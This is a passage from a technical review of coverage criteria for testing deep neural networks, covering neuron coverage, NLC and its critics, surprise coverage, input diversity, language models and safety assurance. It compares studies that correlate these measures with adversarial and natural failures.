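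Other settings could bias the correlation the opposite way. The PGD attacks limited the change to each pixel to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A larger limit makes the attack more likely to succeed and probably also leaves more room to raise coverage.

Researchers could separate these effects by comparing only suites with the same weight and limit. They could also replace the coverage term with an irrelevant one, such as a reward for making the image brighter. If attack success fell just as much, neuron coverage would explain little of the fall.

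Whatever its cause, the trade-off matters to anyone building a test generator, because effort spent on coverage is not spent on finding errors. But the experiment does not show that a high-coverage suite obtained in some other way would be worse at finding defects. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation, not of causation, and write, "We do not claim that NC is useless". They warn against making neuron coverage *the* objective of test generation. They also point out that about 23% of their suites had 100% attack success, so the term did not always do harm.

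### Suites of the same size

In many of the experiments that introduced coverage criteria, researchers compared a test set with a larger one that also included adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues showed that this comparison can be misleading. They measured the k-multisection coverage of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-20 classifier, then added either 5,000 more ordinary images or 5,000 adversarial ones.

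| Suite | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 natural images | 58.53% |
| with 5,000 adversarial images added | 63.83% |
| with 5,000 more natural images added | 64.50% |

Ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than adversarial examples did (last row), so the increase is not specific to adversarial examples. The DeepGauge experiment did not include this control.

Chen and colleagues therefore fixed the suite size at 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs in their main study. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, including classifiers trained on ImageNet, two driving networks and a speech recogniser. For each combination and each way of making adversarial inputs, they built 500 suites with random proportions of natural and adversarial inputs, then computed the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs.

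With suites of 1,000, this gave 29 correlations for each criterion. For neuron coverage, they ranged from −0.86 to 0.34, so none reached the 0.4 that Chen and colleagues call moderate. For k-multisection coverage, one was at least moderate and positive, and 13 were negative. Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their training range, did best, with five correlations that were at least moderate and positive, nine that were weak and positive, and three that were negative.

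The selection below is not typical, but it illustrates how much depends on the criterion and on the way the inputs were altered.

| Network | Altered inputs | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | FGSM | −0.34 | −0.33 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-20 | CW | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 |
| Dave (steering) | parts blocked out | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Dave (steering) | lighting changed | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
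| Chauffeur (steering) | parts blocked out | 0.27 | −0.99 | 0.81 |

The last row has nearly perfect correlations in opposite directions for the same suites, probably because k-multisection coverage ignores outputs above the training range. Inputs that push many neurons out of range can therefore raise one figure and lower the other. Neither change indicates whether the steering angle was wrong.

Chen and colleagues also built suites from natural images alone and correlated coverage with the share that the network misclassified. None of the correlations was even moderate, and about three quarters were not statistically significant. This is a weak test of whether coverage is related to ordinary mistakes, because random suites from the same dataset have nearly the same share of errors. The digit classifier in the study is 98.68% accurate, so a suite of 1,000 images contains about 13 errors,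 give or take four. Even for an ImageNet classifier with 64.73% accuracy, the share of errors would typically vary by only about 1.5 percentage points around 35%. In the mixed suites, by contrast, the adversarial share could be anything from 0% to 100%. With so little variation in natural errors, the study could easily miss a real relation.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, treat the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, but Chen and colleagues cite less encouraging research. A study of Java programs that controlled for suite size found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness, and a study of C and C++ programs found a correlation only sometimes. Given these results for code coverage, a "strong" correlation is a demanding requirement for neuron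 coverage. Consistently positive correlations would be a fairer requirement, but neuron coverage does not meet that either.

### Coverage and robustness

Some researchers asked instead whether higher coverage correlates with a better network. They reasoned that a developer who tests more thoroughly will find more failures and retrain the network on them, making it more robust.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples, for a total of 100 networks. They measured robustness partly with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter its predicted label. A conference version appeared in 2020 under a more neutral title, *An empirical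 study on correlation between coverage and robustness* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues).

Dong and colleagues found a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, between neuron coverage and one robustness measure, the CLEVER score, and no significant correlation with another, the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between any criterion and robustness was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which usually gives values closer to zero than the other common measures. For normally distributed data, a Kendall correlation of −0.29 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.44, so "weak" does not mean quite the same here as in the other studies.

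A bigger problem with this comparison is that all the networks on a dataset had the same test set, so the differences in coverage came from the networks and not from the tests. A wide network with many rarely used neurons will have lower coverage than a compact one, whatever the quality of the test suite. The equivalent for ordinary software would be to run one set of tests on many different programs and check whether those with higher coverage have fewer bugs, which coverage criteria were never meant to predict.

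In a second analysis, closer to the question, Dong and colleagues compared each network's gain in robustness from retraining with the gain in coverage from adding the adversarial examples to the test set. The only significant correlation was a negative one, between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. The attacks had very different success rates, so some networks received many more new examples than others. This should have favoured a positive correlation, since extra examples tend to raise coverage and may also help training.

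Dong and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they say need further study. The criteria may be too weak to tell a robust network from a fragile one. Retraining also differs from fixing a bug, because it can change the whole network unpredictably, while a programmer who repairs one line leaves the rest of the program alone. If the second explanation is right, a test suite could be very good at exposing defects and still not lead to a better network, so retraining studies would be weak evidence of how well a suite detects defects.

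### Choosing examples for coverage

Dong and colleagues took their adversarial examples from ordinary attacks without selecting them for coverage, whereas Yan and colleagues selected theirs by coverage. For each of eight classifiers (of digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or house numbers), they generated a large pool of adversarial examples, picked the 250 that raised coverage most and added them to the training set. They did this ten times, adding 2,500 images in total, and trained a network on each of the resulting sets.

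Coverage rose, but robustness did not rise with it. Yan and colleagues correlated 12 coverage measures with 11 measures of how well attacks worked, and none of the 132 correlations exceeded 0.4 in absolute value.

However, neither quantity could change much. The original training set already had 100% neuron coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and coverage under some other criteria started above 98%. The 2,500 new images were also only 3–5% of the training data. Under these conditions, a lack of correlation would be expected even if the criterion were mildly useful.

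Yang and colleagues replicated the study in 2022 and added a larger network (ResNet-56), a dataset of satellite images and another attack, FGSM. They found that examples that improve coverage are no better for retraining than other examples. This comparison is more direct than a correlation across ten steps, because the retraining stays the same and only the choice of examples changes.

### Different failures

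Both groups also compared coverage-driven generators with gradient attacks. Yan and colleagues compared PGD, a gradient attack, with DeepHunter, a tool that blurs, rotates, brightens or otherwise alters images and keeps the changes that raise coverage. They concluded that coverage can guide a search towards adversarial examples, but that effective adversarial examples may not raise coverage. DeepHunter's changes to the images were also larger and more visible than PGD's. Yan and colleagues compare DeepHunter's images to inputs that break a program's stated assumptions, where a failure is weak evidence about the program's quality.

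In the replication, gradient attacks again found more failures than coverage-driven tools (p < 0.001). This is unsurprising because a gradient attack searches directly for misclassified inputs, while a coverage-driven tool tries to increase coverage and finds misclassified inputs along the way.

Coverage-driven testing and gradient attacks also found different defects. Networks that Yan and colleagues had retrained against PGD remained vulnerable to the coverage-driven changes, and those retrained on coverage-driven images remained vulnerable to PGD. A tester who ran only gradient attacks would therefore miss some failures that DeepHunter finds. This difference, which a count of failures would not show, is probably the best argument for coverage-driven testing in any of these studies.

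The argument still has a gap, because DeepHunter is guided by coverage and also makes different kinds of changes from PGD. A network trained on faint pixel noise may be unprepared for blurred or rotated images, regardless of how the tester chose them. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting the coverage-driven methods to differentiable changes, which a gradient attack can also make. Retraining with gradient attacks still did not repair the failures, so the difference does not come only from operations unavailable to a gradient method. Showing that coverage is responsible would also require applying the same changes at random, without coverage feedback, and finding fewer of these failures.

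### Adversarial inputs and natural mistakes

Most of the positive correlations reported between neuron coverage and defect detection come from test suites that contain adversarial inputs. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that these correlations provide little evidence about natural mistakes. They note that earlier studies found no significant correlation when the failures were natural.

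One likely reason is that an attack can change an image in ways that ordinary images hardly vary, which pushes neurons to values they never reached in training. This raises coverage under criteria that count unusual values. But a network may misclassify an ordinary image without any neuron taking an unusual value. For example, a 4 with an almost closed top looks partly like a 9, so the neurons for both digits may be moderately active, well within their normal ranges. The network gets the digit wrong, but the image adds little to the test suite's coverage.

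Chen and colleagues' results for ResNet-20 fit this explanation. Strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of FGSM images but only 0.14 with the share of CW images. Both methods alter images to fool the network, but only CW minimizes the change. The difference in correlation therefore suggests that the criterion depends more on how much an image was changed than on whether the network mislabels it.

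Aghababaeyan and colleagues also question an assumption behind coverage. Testers of ordinary software can hope that inputs which run the same code will either all pass or all fail, so one test per piece of code is enough. Adversarial examples break this assumption because a network can classify one image correctly and a nearly identical one wrongly, even when both activate nearly the same neurons. A tester can therefore infer little from one covering input about the next input that activates those neurons.

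Their own experiment is unusual because it estimates faults instead of counting failures. They grouped misclassified inputs by their visual features and by how the network misclassified them, and treated each group as one fault. Fifty barred 7s misclassified in the same way would then count as one fault, while ten unrelated mistakes would count as ten. Across four datasets and five networks, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults in natural test sets.

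This is stronger evidence against coverage as a measure than a count of failures, because a varied suite should expose many different faults. The grouping is the weak point, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues assume that similar mistakes have the same cause, and there is no independent record of a network's faults to check this against. Planted faults would provide one, but they would be less realistic.

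They also found no correlation between coverage and the diversity of the images, although a measure of diversity computed without running the network did correlate with faults. This seems to contradict Usman and colleagues, who measured higher neuron coverage for suites with all ten digits than for narrower ones, such as a suite of only 1s, except at a threshold of zero. But a suite of only 1s is an extreme case. Coverage may differ between it and a normal suite and still be too coarse to rank suites that all contain a reasonable mixture.

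### Testing without known answers

Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*. They point out that earlier studies assumed an oracle, a way to know the right answer, which testers often lack. Without one, a tester can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent. For example, a tester can check that a photograph and its mirror image get the same label without knowing what the photograph shows.

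In this setting, Zhou and colleagues used correlation analysis and found that some neuron coverage metrics usefully measure how comprehensive a test set is. But the same metrics were not robust enough in a second analysis, of what they call invariability. A metric that tends to rise with the quality of a test suite can help a tester choose between suites, but if it is also unstable, it cannot support a rule such as "stop testing at 90% coverage".

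The positive correlation does not necessarily conflict with the negative results on natural mistakes. Metamorphic testing uses altered copies of inputs, and coverage may respond more to alterations than to errors, as it seems to with adversarial examples. DeepConcolic's proxy oracle is also a kind of metamorphic relation, since it requires an image and a slightly changed copy to get the same label. The setting Zhou and colleagues studied is therefore closer to DeepConcolic's than a suite of natural photographs would be.

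### What was tested of the MC/DC-style criteria

Almost all of this evidence concerns neuron coverage and the DeepGauge criteria. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured only neuron coverage. Dong and colleagues mention the MC/DC-style criteria but did not include them among their eight coverage metrics, and Yan and colleagues did not measure them either. Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Chen and colleagues tested such a criterion. That was the small experiment described earlier, with a correlation of −0.54 between SS coverage and the adversarial share. (Their study has also circulated as *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*.)

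Dong and colleagues found that neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and top-k coverage tend to rise and fall together, as do the two criteria for values outside the training range. Yan and colleagues likewise report that most criteria correlate with one another. Several negative results for such similar criteria are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent results. They also provide little evidence about SS coverage, which depends on pairs of tests.

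The figure of −0.54 itself needs caution for the same reason. Two unrelated images rarely meet an SS requirement, so the likeliest pairs are an image and its own adversarial copy. Chen and colleagues drew suites of 1,000 at random from 10,000 test images and 10,000 adversarial ones. If a fraction $\alpha$ of a suite is adversarial, the expected number of images that appear together with their own copies is about

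$$\frac{1000\,\alpha \times 1000\,(1-\alpha)}{10{,}000} = 100\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

An even mixture contains 25 matching pairs out of almost 500,000 pairs, while a suite that is nearly all natural or nearly all adversarial contains close to zero. The measured coverage may therefore depend partly on how many matching pairs a suite happens to contain. That alone would not produce a steady decline, so something else must also contribute to the negative correlation.

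Sun and colleagues proposed these criteria along with methods for constructing suitable pairs. A closer test of their proposal would use DeepConcolic to build suites with different levels of SS coverage but the same number of tests and the same distance limit, then compare the distinct faults that each suite exposes.

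## Newer criteria and what a coverage measure should satisfy

If neuron coverage is a poor guide to defects, one possible reason is that it counts neurons individually. Yuanyuan Yuan, Qi Pang and Shuai Wang argue this in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (conference version 2023). They point out that the neurons in a layer work together, and that a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect the prediction, whereas a line of code that never runs has no effect. Their alternative, NLC ("NeuraL Coverage"), measures how widely the outputs of whole layers vary over a test suite.

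### How NLC works

Yuan and colleagues set eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Four concern what it measures: it should treat neuron outputs as continuous numbers and reflect how the outputs in a layer correlate, how they are distributed, and where they are dense or sparse. The other four are practical. A tester should be able to include knowledge from the training data, compute the measure with fast matrix operations, update it with little computation as new tests arrive, and use it without choosing any parameters. The last requirement addresses neuron coverage's heavy dependence on the threshold.

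For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output over the tests. For two neurons $i$ and $j$ with outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$, it uses the covariance

$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big]$$

which is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. NLC averages the absolute values of all the covariances in a layer and adds up the layers:

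$$NLC = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\varsigma_{ij}|$$

where $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$.

### The reported advantage

Yuan and colleagues first tested whether NLC detects a repetitive suite. They added faint random noise to copies of 100 randomly chosen test images to build two suites, one as large as the original test set and the other ten times as large. They expected a good criterion to rank the real test set first, the larger set of copies second and the smaller set last. The table gives each suite's increase in coverage over the training data for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

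| Measure | 10,000 test images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 8.52% | 28.37% | 26.96% |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC gives the expected order here. Under the two older criteria, even the smaller set of copies increased coverage more than the real images did.

NLC also increased with adversarial examples. On the same classifier, the test images raised it by about 1.0, and adversarial versions made with PGD raised it by 8.6. As a control, Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images with the same kind of attack but kept only changes that left the prediction intact. These images raised NLC by only 0.20. They conclude that NLC responds to errors rather than just to the alterations. However, the control suite had a tenth as many images as each of the other two,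 which may partly explain its small effect. A fairer comparison would use 1,000 images of each kind.

The third test used NLC to guide a search that repeatedly altered images, for instance by rotating or blurring them, and kept the results that raised NLC. With this guidance, 8,716 of 10,000 generated CIFAR-10 images caused errors, compared with 4,730 for random changes. On ImageNet the figures were 9,975 and 6,448, and the wrong predictions were spread over more classes (732 instead of 595). Some of the advantage may come from extra attempts, because the guided search could try up to 50 changes before keeping one, while the random search always kept its first.

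### Adding, reordering and stopping

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, presented at a software engineering conference in 2026, Jinhan Kim and four co-authors argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Their first objection is that adding tests can lower it. Coverage should be monotonic: if suite $Y$ contains every test in suite $X$, then

$$f(X) \le f(Y)$$

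because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests have covered. NLC violates this. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 bring it down to 62.5, although the larger suite can do everything that the smaller one could.

This happens often. If $n$ tests have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a new output $x$ lowers the variance whenever

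$$|x - \mu| < \sigma\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}}$$

For normally distributed outputs and a large suite, about 68% of new tests satisfy this. Most ordinary tests would therefore lower a neuron's contribution.

Yuan and colleagues were aware of the problem and updated NLC only when a new test increased it. The value then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and the tester ignores +5 and −5 because they would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25 and rises to 62.5 after +10 and −10, so the same four tests give a value 37.5% lower.

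Kim and colleagues measured this effect on three networks for each dataset by shuffling the test set 20 times. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC was 0.84–4.22% on CIFAR-10 and 7.46–10.42% on ImageNet. Differences this large would not change the conclusions from the table above, where values differ by a factor of two or more, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two similar suites.

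One could remove the dependence on order by taking the highest variance that any subset of the tests reaches. For a single neuron, that subset is always the test with the lowest output and the test with the highest, which gives

$$\frac{(\max - \min)^2}{4}$$

This repaired measure is monotonic, but it ignores every test between the two extremes. It would no longer describe how the outputs are distributed, which was the reason for using variance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a measure of the volume covered might satisfy both aims, but warn that it could be hard to compute.

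Their third objection is that NLC has no upper bound. A tester cannot convert it into a percentage, list the remaining goals or tell when to stop. Yuan and colleagues reply that they deliberately set no maximum because nobody can currently eliminate mispredictions, and that developers should raise NLC as far as they can. They also suggest that exploration is nearly complete once NLC stops rising, but NLC would also stop rising if the tester kept adding inputs similar to the old ones.

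The lack of a common scale also rules out comparisons between networks. The same CIFAR-10 test set raised NLC by 0.6 on one network and by 404 on another. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and biases leading into a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights leading out of it by 10 changes no predictions, but it makes the layer's contribution to NLC 100 times as large.

### A test that NLC would ignore

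The DeepXplore paper's imaginary classifier, which mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, illustrates another weakness, which concerns the covariances. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one for "nose" and one for "red", each outputting 1 if its feature is present and 0 otherwise.

A suite with an ordinary face (1, 0) and a red car (0, 1) gives each neuron a variance of 0.25 and the pair a covariance of −0.25, so NLC for the layer is 0.25. Adding the clown (1, 1) changes the variances to 0.22 and the covariance to −0.11, so NLC falls to 0.17. This classifier gets only the clown wrong, and a tester who updated NLC only when it rose would ignore the clown.

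NLC falls because the two neurons are perfectly correlated in the first suite, and NLC counts strong correlation as high coverage. An image with a new combination of features weakens the correlation. Kim and colleagues also criticize the sum for counting every covariance twice and every variance only once. They propose using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume the outputs occupy. In the clown example, the determinant rises from 0 to 0.04.

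For a single neuron, the determinant equals the variance, so it still falls from 100 to 62.5 in the earlier example, and Kim and colleagues concede that the basic objections remain. The determinant is also zero whenever any neuron in the layer has the same output for every test. One permanently inactive ReLU neuron would therefore keep it at zero, however much the outputs of the other neurons vary.

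Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer, which holds the label scores in these classifiers, contributes over 89% of the total NLC in every network they tested. NLC may therefore mostly measure how much the network's outputs vary. That would help explain why searching for higher NLC produces many wrong predictions in many classes, but it would make NLC a weak measure of what happens inside the network.

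### Faulty variants and the purpose of coverage

Kim and colleagues also dispute the rankings that Yuan and colleagues treated as correct. For the noisy copies, they argue that 100 randomly chosen images can represent a test set quite well. They compared each suite's distribution of neuron activity with the full test set's, and copies of 100 random images were almost 200 times closer than copies of 100 similar images. This shows that a suite's diversity depends on how it is measured. But similar average activity does not make 100 scenes as good a test as 10,000, and few testers would choose the copies.

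The experiment on faults used mutants, which are variants of a network with deliberately planted mistakes. The tool DeepCrime created 101 mutants for CIFAR-10 by imitating common developer errors. A test suite "kills" a mutant if the suite's results distinguish the mutant from the original network. The ordinary test set killed 44 mutants. A set of images altered adversarially, but without changing how the original network classified them, killed 46.

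Yuan and colleagues had ranked such altered images below the ordinary test set because they cause no errors. The result contradicts that ranking, since the altered images exposed planted faults at least as well. But the difference was only two mutants, and the experiment does not test whether NLC or any other criterion predicts how many mutants a suite kills.

Kim and colleagues conclude more broadly that a test suite's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single test that crashes a program reveals a fault but covers little code, and a large suite of routine tests may cover most of the code without revealing any faults. They therefore see no reason why a suite of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set.

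This is a good answer to one kind of experiment, but it does not explain what coverage is for. Later in the same paper, Kim and colleagues write that a criterion's main goal is to ensure that a test set can detect all or most faults. Both statements can hold if a suite that covers everything misses few faults, even though a suite can also find a fault without covering much. Someone still has to show that suites with full coverage miss few faults in neural networks.

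For ordinary code, part of the link between coverage and fault detection is logical, because tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero provides a similar guarantee. If a ReLU neuron is inactive in every test, its outgoing weights never affect the output, so no test can reveal an error in them. This guarantee is small, because most mistakes of trained networks probably depend on combinations of neurons, as in the clown example. NLC lacks even this guarantee, because a low value does not identify any part of the network that the tests have missed.

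The distinction also does not explain the weak results for equally large suites of natural images, because those studies did not rely on the assumption that a few edge cases would have high coverage.

For future evaluations, Kim and colleagues recommend using planted or real faults, and sequences of test suites in which each suite contains the previous one. The sequences alone are a weak test, because any measure that never falls as tests are added will rank the suites correctly, including a simple count of the tests. A criterion would have to predict the number of faults better than that count does. Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey lists the correlation between structural coverage and testing objectives among the open challenges.

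### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage compares the network's behaviour on each test input with its behaviour on the training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) defines an input's surprise as the difference between the two. A good test should be surprising, but not too surprising, since an image of pure static would be very surprising but of little use.

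The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two measures of surprise. One estimates how likely the network is to have seen a similar input in training, and the other measures the distance between its neuron activity for the new input and for the training data. Surprise has no natural maximum, so the tester sets lower and upper bounds and divides the range between them into buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. Unlike NLC, it cannot fall when tests are added, does not depend on their order and has a maximum of 100%.

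The evidence linking surprise coverage to faults is weak. On natural images, Aghababaeyan and colleagues mostly found no significant correlation between it and the number of faults a suite exposed. Yuan and colleagues found that it responds to how unusual the inputs are. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, 10,000 ordinary test images added 146 buckets under the distance version, while the 1,000 altered images that caused no errors added 463. The distance version is also slow, taking 433 seconds for 10,000 small images, compared with 4.4 seconds for NLC.

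Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, two of NLC's five critics, created surprise coverage with Robert Feldt, and it did poorly in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues. The critics' arguments about monotonicity and order do not depend on this history, since anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Measuring the inputs

Two other approaches do not use the tested network's internals. One, input-domain coverage, uses a variational autoencoder, a second network that learns to summarise each input as a short list of features. The tester counts how many combinations of feature values the tests contain. For example, ten features divided into five ranges each give 45 pairs of features with 25 combinations of ranges per pair, or 1,125 requirements.

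If the features included "nose" and "red", this criterion would require the clown. Kim and colleagues describe the correlation between input-domain coverage and fault detection as strong. However, the criterion depends on which features the autoencoder learns, and some combinations of them may never occur in reality. It also gives every network the same result on the same inputs, so it cannot show that one network needs different tests from another.

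Aghababaeyan and colleagues instead measured the diversity of a test set as a whole. They used VGG-16, an existing image classifier, to turn each image into a list of features, and placed these lists in the rows of a matrix $V$. The geometric diversity of the test set $S$ is

$$G(S) = \det(VV^{T})$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. If the second image has the features (0.6, 0.8) instead, it is only 0.64, because the two images are more alike. Two identical images give zero.

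Geometric diversity was positively but weakly correlated with the number of faults in natural test sets. Across four combinations of network and dataset and five suite sizes, the rank correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39. Even at 0.39, diversity accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking of suites by faults. Nearly all of these correlations were statistically significant, while most of those for the coverage criteria were not.

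Part of the correlation may also come from the method, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to group misclassified images into faults. A suite that is spread out in this feature space might reach more groups for that reason alone. To check, they grouped all the test images, including the correctly classified ones, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of these groups in a suite and its number of faults. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because they did not repeat the main analysis with independent features.

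They also have some evidence that the groups represent real faults. They retrained a network on 85% of the images in one group and tested it on the other 15%, all of which it had originally misclassified. For the ten largest groups on one CIFAR-10 network, the retrained network correctly classified an average of 67% of these images, compared with 28% of the images in other groups. Images in the same group therefore seem to share a cause to some extent, although the improvement in other groups shows that the causes overlap.

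Geometric diversity fails some of the tests that Kim and colleagues apply to NLC. A suite containing only the image (1, 0) has a diversity of 1, and adding the image (0.6, 0.8) lowers it to 0.64. The measure is suitable for comparing suites of equal size, but not for tracking progress as a suite grows.

| Measure | New tests cannot lower it | Order does not matter | Usable maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
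| Neuron coverage | yes | yes | yes |
| Surprise coverage | yes | yes | yes |
| Input-domain coverage | yes | yes | yes |
| NLC, plain formula | no | yes | no |
| NLC, updated only when it rises | only if they run last | no | no |
| Geometric diversity | no | yes | no |

Neuron coverage has all three properties and geometric diversity has only one, yet geometric diversity was more consistently related to faults. A tester needs these properties to use a measure as a target, but the properties do not guarantee that a suite reaching the target will expose more faults.

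### Language models

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage criteria on Transformer language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The criteria were neuron coverage, three from DeepGauge, NLC and one based on causal links between neurons. The models are small and old by 2026 standards, but the experiment includes a control that many earlier studies lacked.

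For the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 altered versions that the model got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. The alterations in the two sets could be very similar. In one example, a model that judged whether two questions were equivalent gave the same answer after "How" became "Htow", but a different one after "medicine" became "medicwne". The table shows the average increase in coverage for models with the same basic design as Llama-2.

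| Criterion | Harmless alterations | Alterations that caused errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

The middle column shows that nearly all of the increase in boundary coverage comes from the altered text and very little from the errors. Without that column, boundary coverage would look like an excellent detector of errors. Across all criteria and model types, the texts that caused errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than the harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester. Neuron coverage at the high threshold is a partial exception in the table, though its advantage was only 0.2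 points for the other two model types.

The results for NLC support the objections of Kim and colleagues. Plain NLC fell every time Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts to the original suite. The version that updates only upwards rose in some cases and fell in others. It can fall because its value also depends on the order of the tests. Neither version distinguished errors from harmless changes to a statistically significant degree.

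Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over all the words in a text, so an unusual response to a single word would mostly disappear. Tracking activity word by word, as testRNN does for recurrent networks, might reveal a larger difference.

Coverage was slightly more useful for generating tests. Using criteria based on single neurons to guide generation increased the number of adversarial texts by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and by 3.35% according to its introduction. Either gain is small given the extra computation required on a large model.

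Neither this study nor the one by Yuan and colleagues measured SS coverage. Both left it out largely because of the computation it requires.

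## What the findings mean for safety assurance

Assurance is the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sun and colleagues, who developed the MC/DC-style criteria, concede that it is debatable how far coverage ensures correct behaviour, even in ordinary programs. They argue that high coverage can still increase users' confidence, and that their kind of testing helps developers compare networks in a safety argument. Huang and colleagues write that testing lacks the provable guarantees of formal verification, but that the tests it produces can support an assurance case when the network passes them.

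Even a modest contribution needs a reason to count coverage as evidence. Huang and colleagues give the intuition that high coverage means the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour, so the network is less likely to contain undetected bugs. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The coverage requirements represent what matters in the network.
2. A test suite that meets them leaves fewer defects undetected.
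3. Testers can meet the requirements, and so know when to stop.
4. An unmet requirement points to something that engineers can fix.

### Do neurons represent what matters?

Unlike a line of ordinary code, which a programmer writes for a purpose, a neuron has no assigned purpose, so the first premise assumes that neurons come to detect meaningful features during training. Even if they do, a failure may depend on a combination of features, as with the red-nosed clown in the DeepXplore paper.

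Coverage can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. In the toy network from the earlier sections, multiplying the weights into $n_{2,1}$ by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every later value unchanged, because ReLU preserves the factor of 10. But for the input (0, 1), the first hidden layer now outputs 10, 0 and 1 instead of 1, 0 and 1. With scaled outputs and a threshold of 0.75, the input now covers only one of the three neurons instead of two.

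This change does not affect SS coverage, which depends only on signs, but duplicating a neuron does. Replacing $n_{2,1}$ with two identical copies, each with its outgoing weights halved, leaves the network's function unchanged. However, the copies always change sign together, so no two tests can flip one while the other keeps its sign. This makes six of the 12 pairs between the hidden layers impossible to cover, so SS coverage cannot exceed 50%. Exact copies are probably rare in trained networks, but neurons that nearly always change sign together would cause a similar problem.

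Ordinary code also has this problem to some extent, since a programmer can change what MC/DC requires by splitting one decision into nested "if" statements. But programmers usually choose a structure that other people can read and review, while training sets the weights without regard to readability.

### Does a covered suite leave fewer defects?

The evidence for the second premise is weak. Among test suites of equal size, neuron coverage has no consistent relation to the number of failures found, and the one correlation measured for SS coverage was negative.

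These studies count the failures that a test suite finds, but an assurance case depends on those that remain after testing. In avionics, engineers fix each failure and rerun the tests until they all pass. A neural network rarely reaches that point. LeNet-5 was 92.8% accurate in the study by Usman and colleagues, so it failed on about 720 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Its developers could retrain it, but retraining changes the whole network and may introduce new errors.

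A tester therefore usually ends up with an error rate and a coverage figure. Very low coverage is a fair reason to look more closely at a test set, but high coverage is not a good reason to trust it. Usman and colleagues suggest that coverage shows how far to trust the error rate, but in their experiment with 800-image suites, neuron coverage at a threshold of zero was 100% whether a suite contained one digit or all ten. Accuracy also hardly differed (97.0% and 96.6%), so a tester could not tell from either number that the one-digit suite left out the other nine.

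### When can testing stop?

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim and colleagues consider it essential that any coverage measure be usable as a stopping criterion. They also acknowledge that 100% coverage is impractical even for ordinary software, because some requirements are impossible to meet or not worth the effort. According to a standard textbook they cite, impossible requirements are rare in practice. An engineer can often recognise one by reading the code.

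Requirements that no input can meet may be much more common in neural networks than in conventional software, and harder to recognise, since DeepConcolic's list of failures does not separate them from requirements that would have taken too long to meet. Even on TinyTaxiNet, the small runway network, the full test set apparently left 139 of 192 pairs uncovered under SS, and a tester who wanted to stop there would have to explain all of them.

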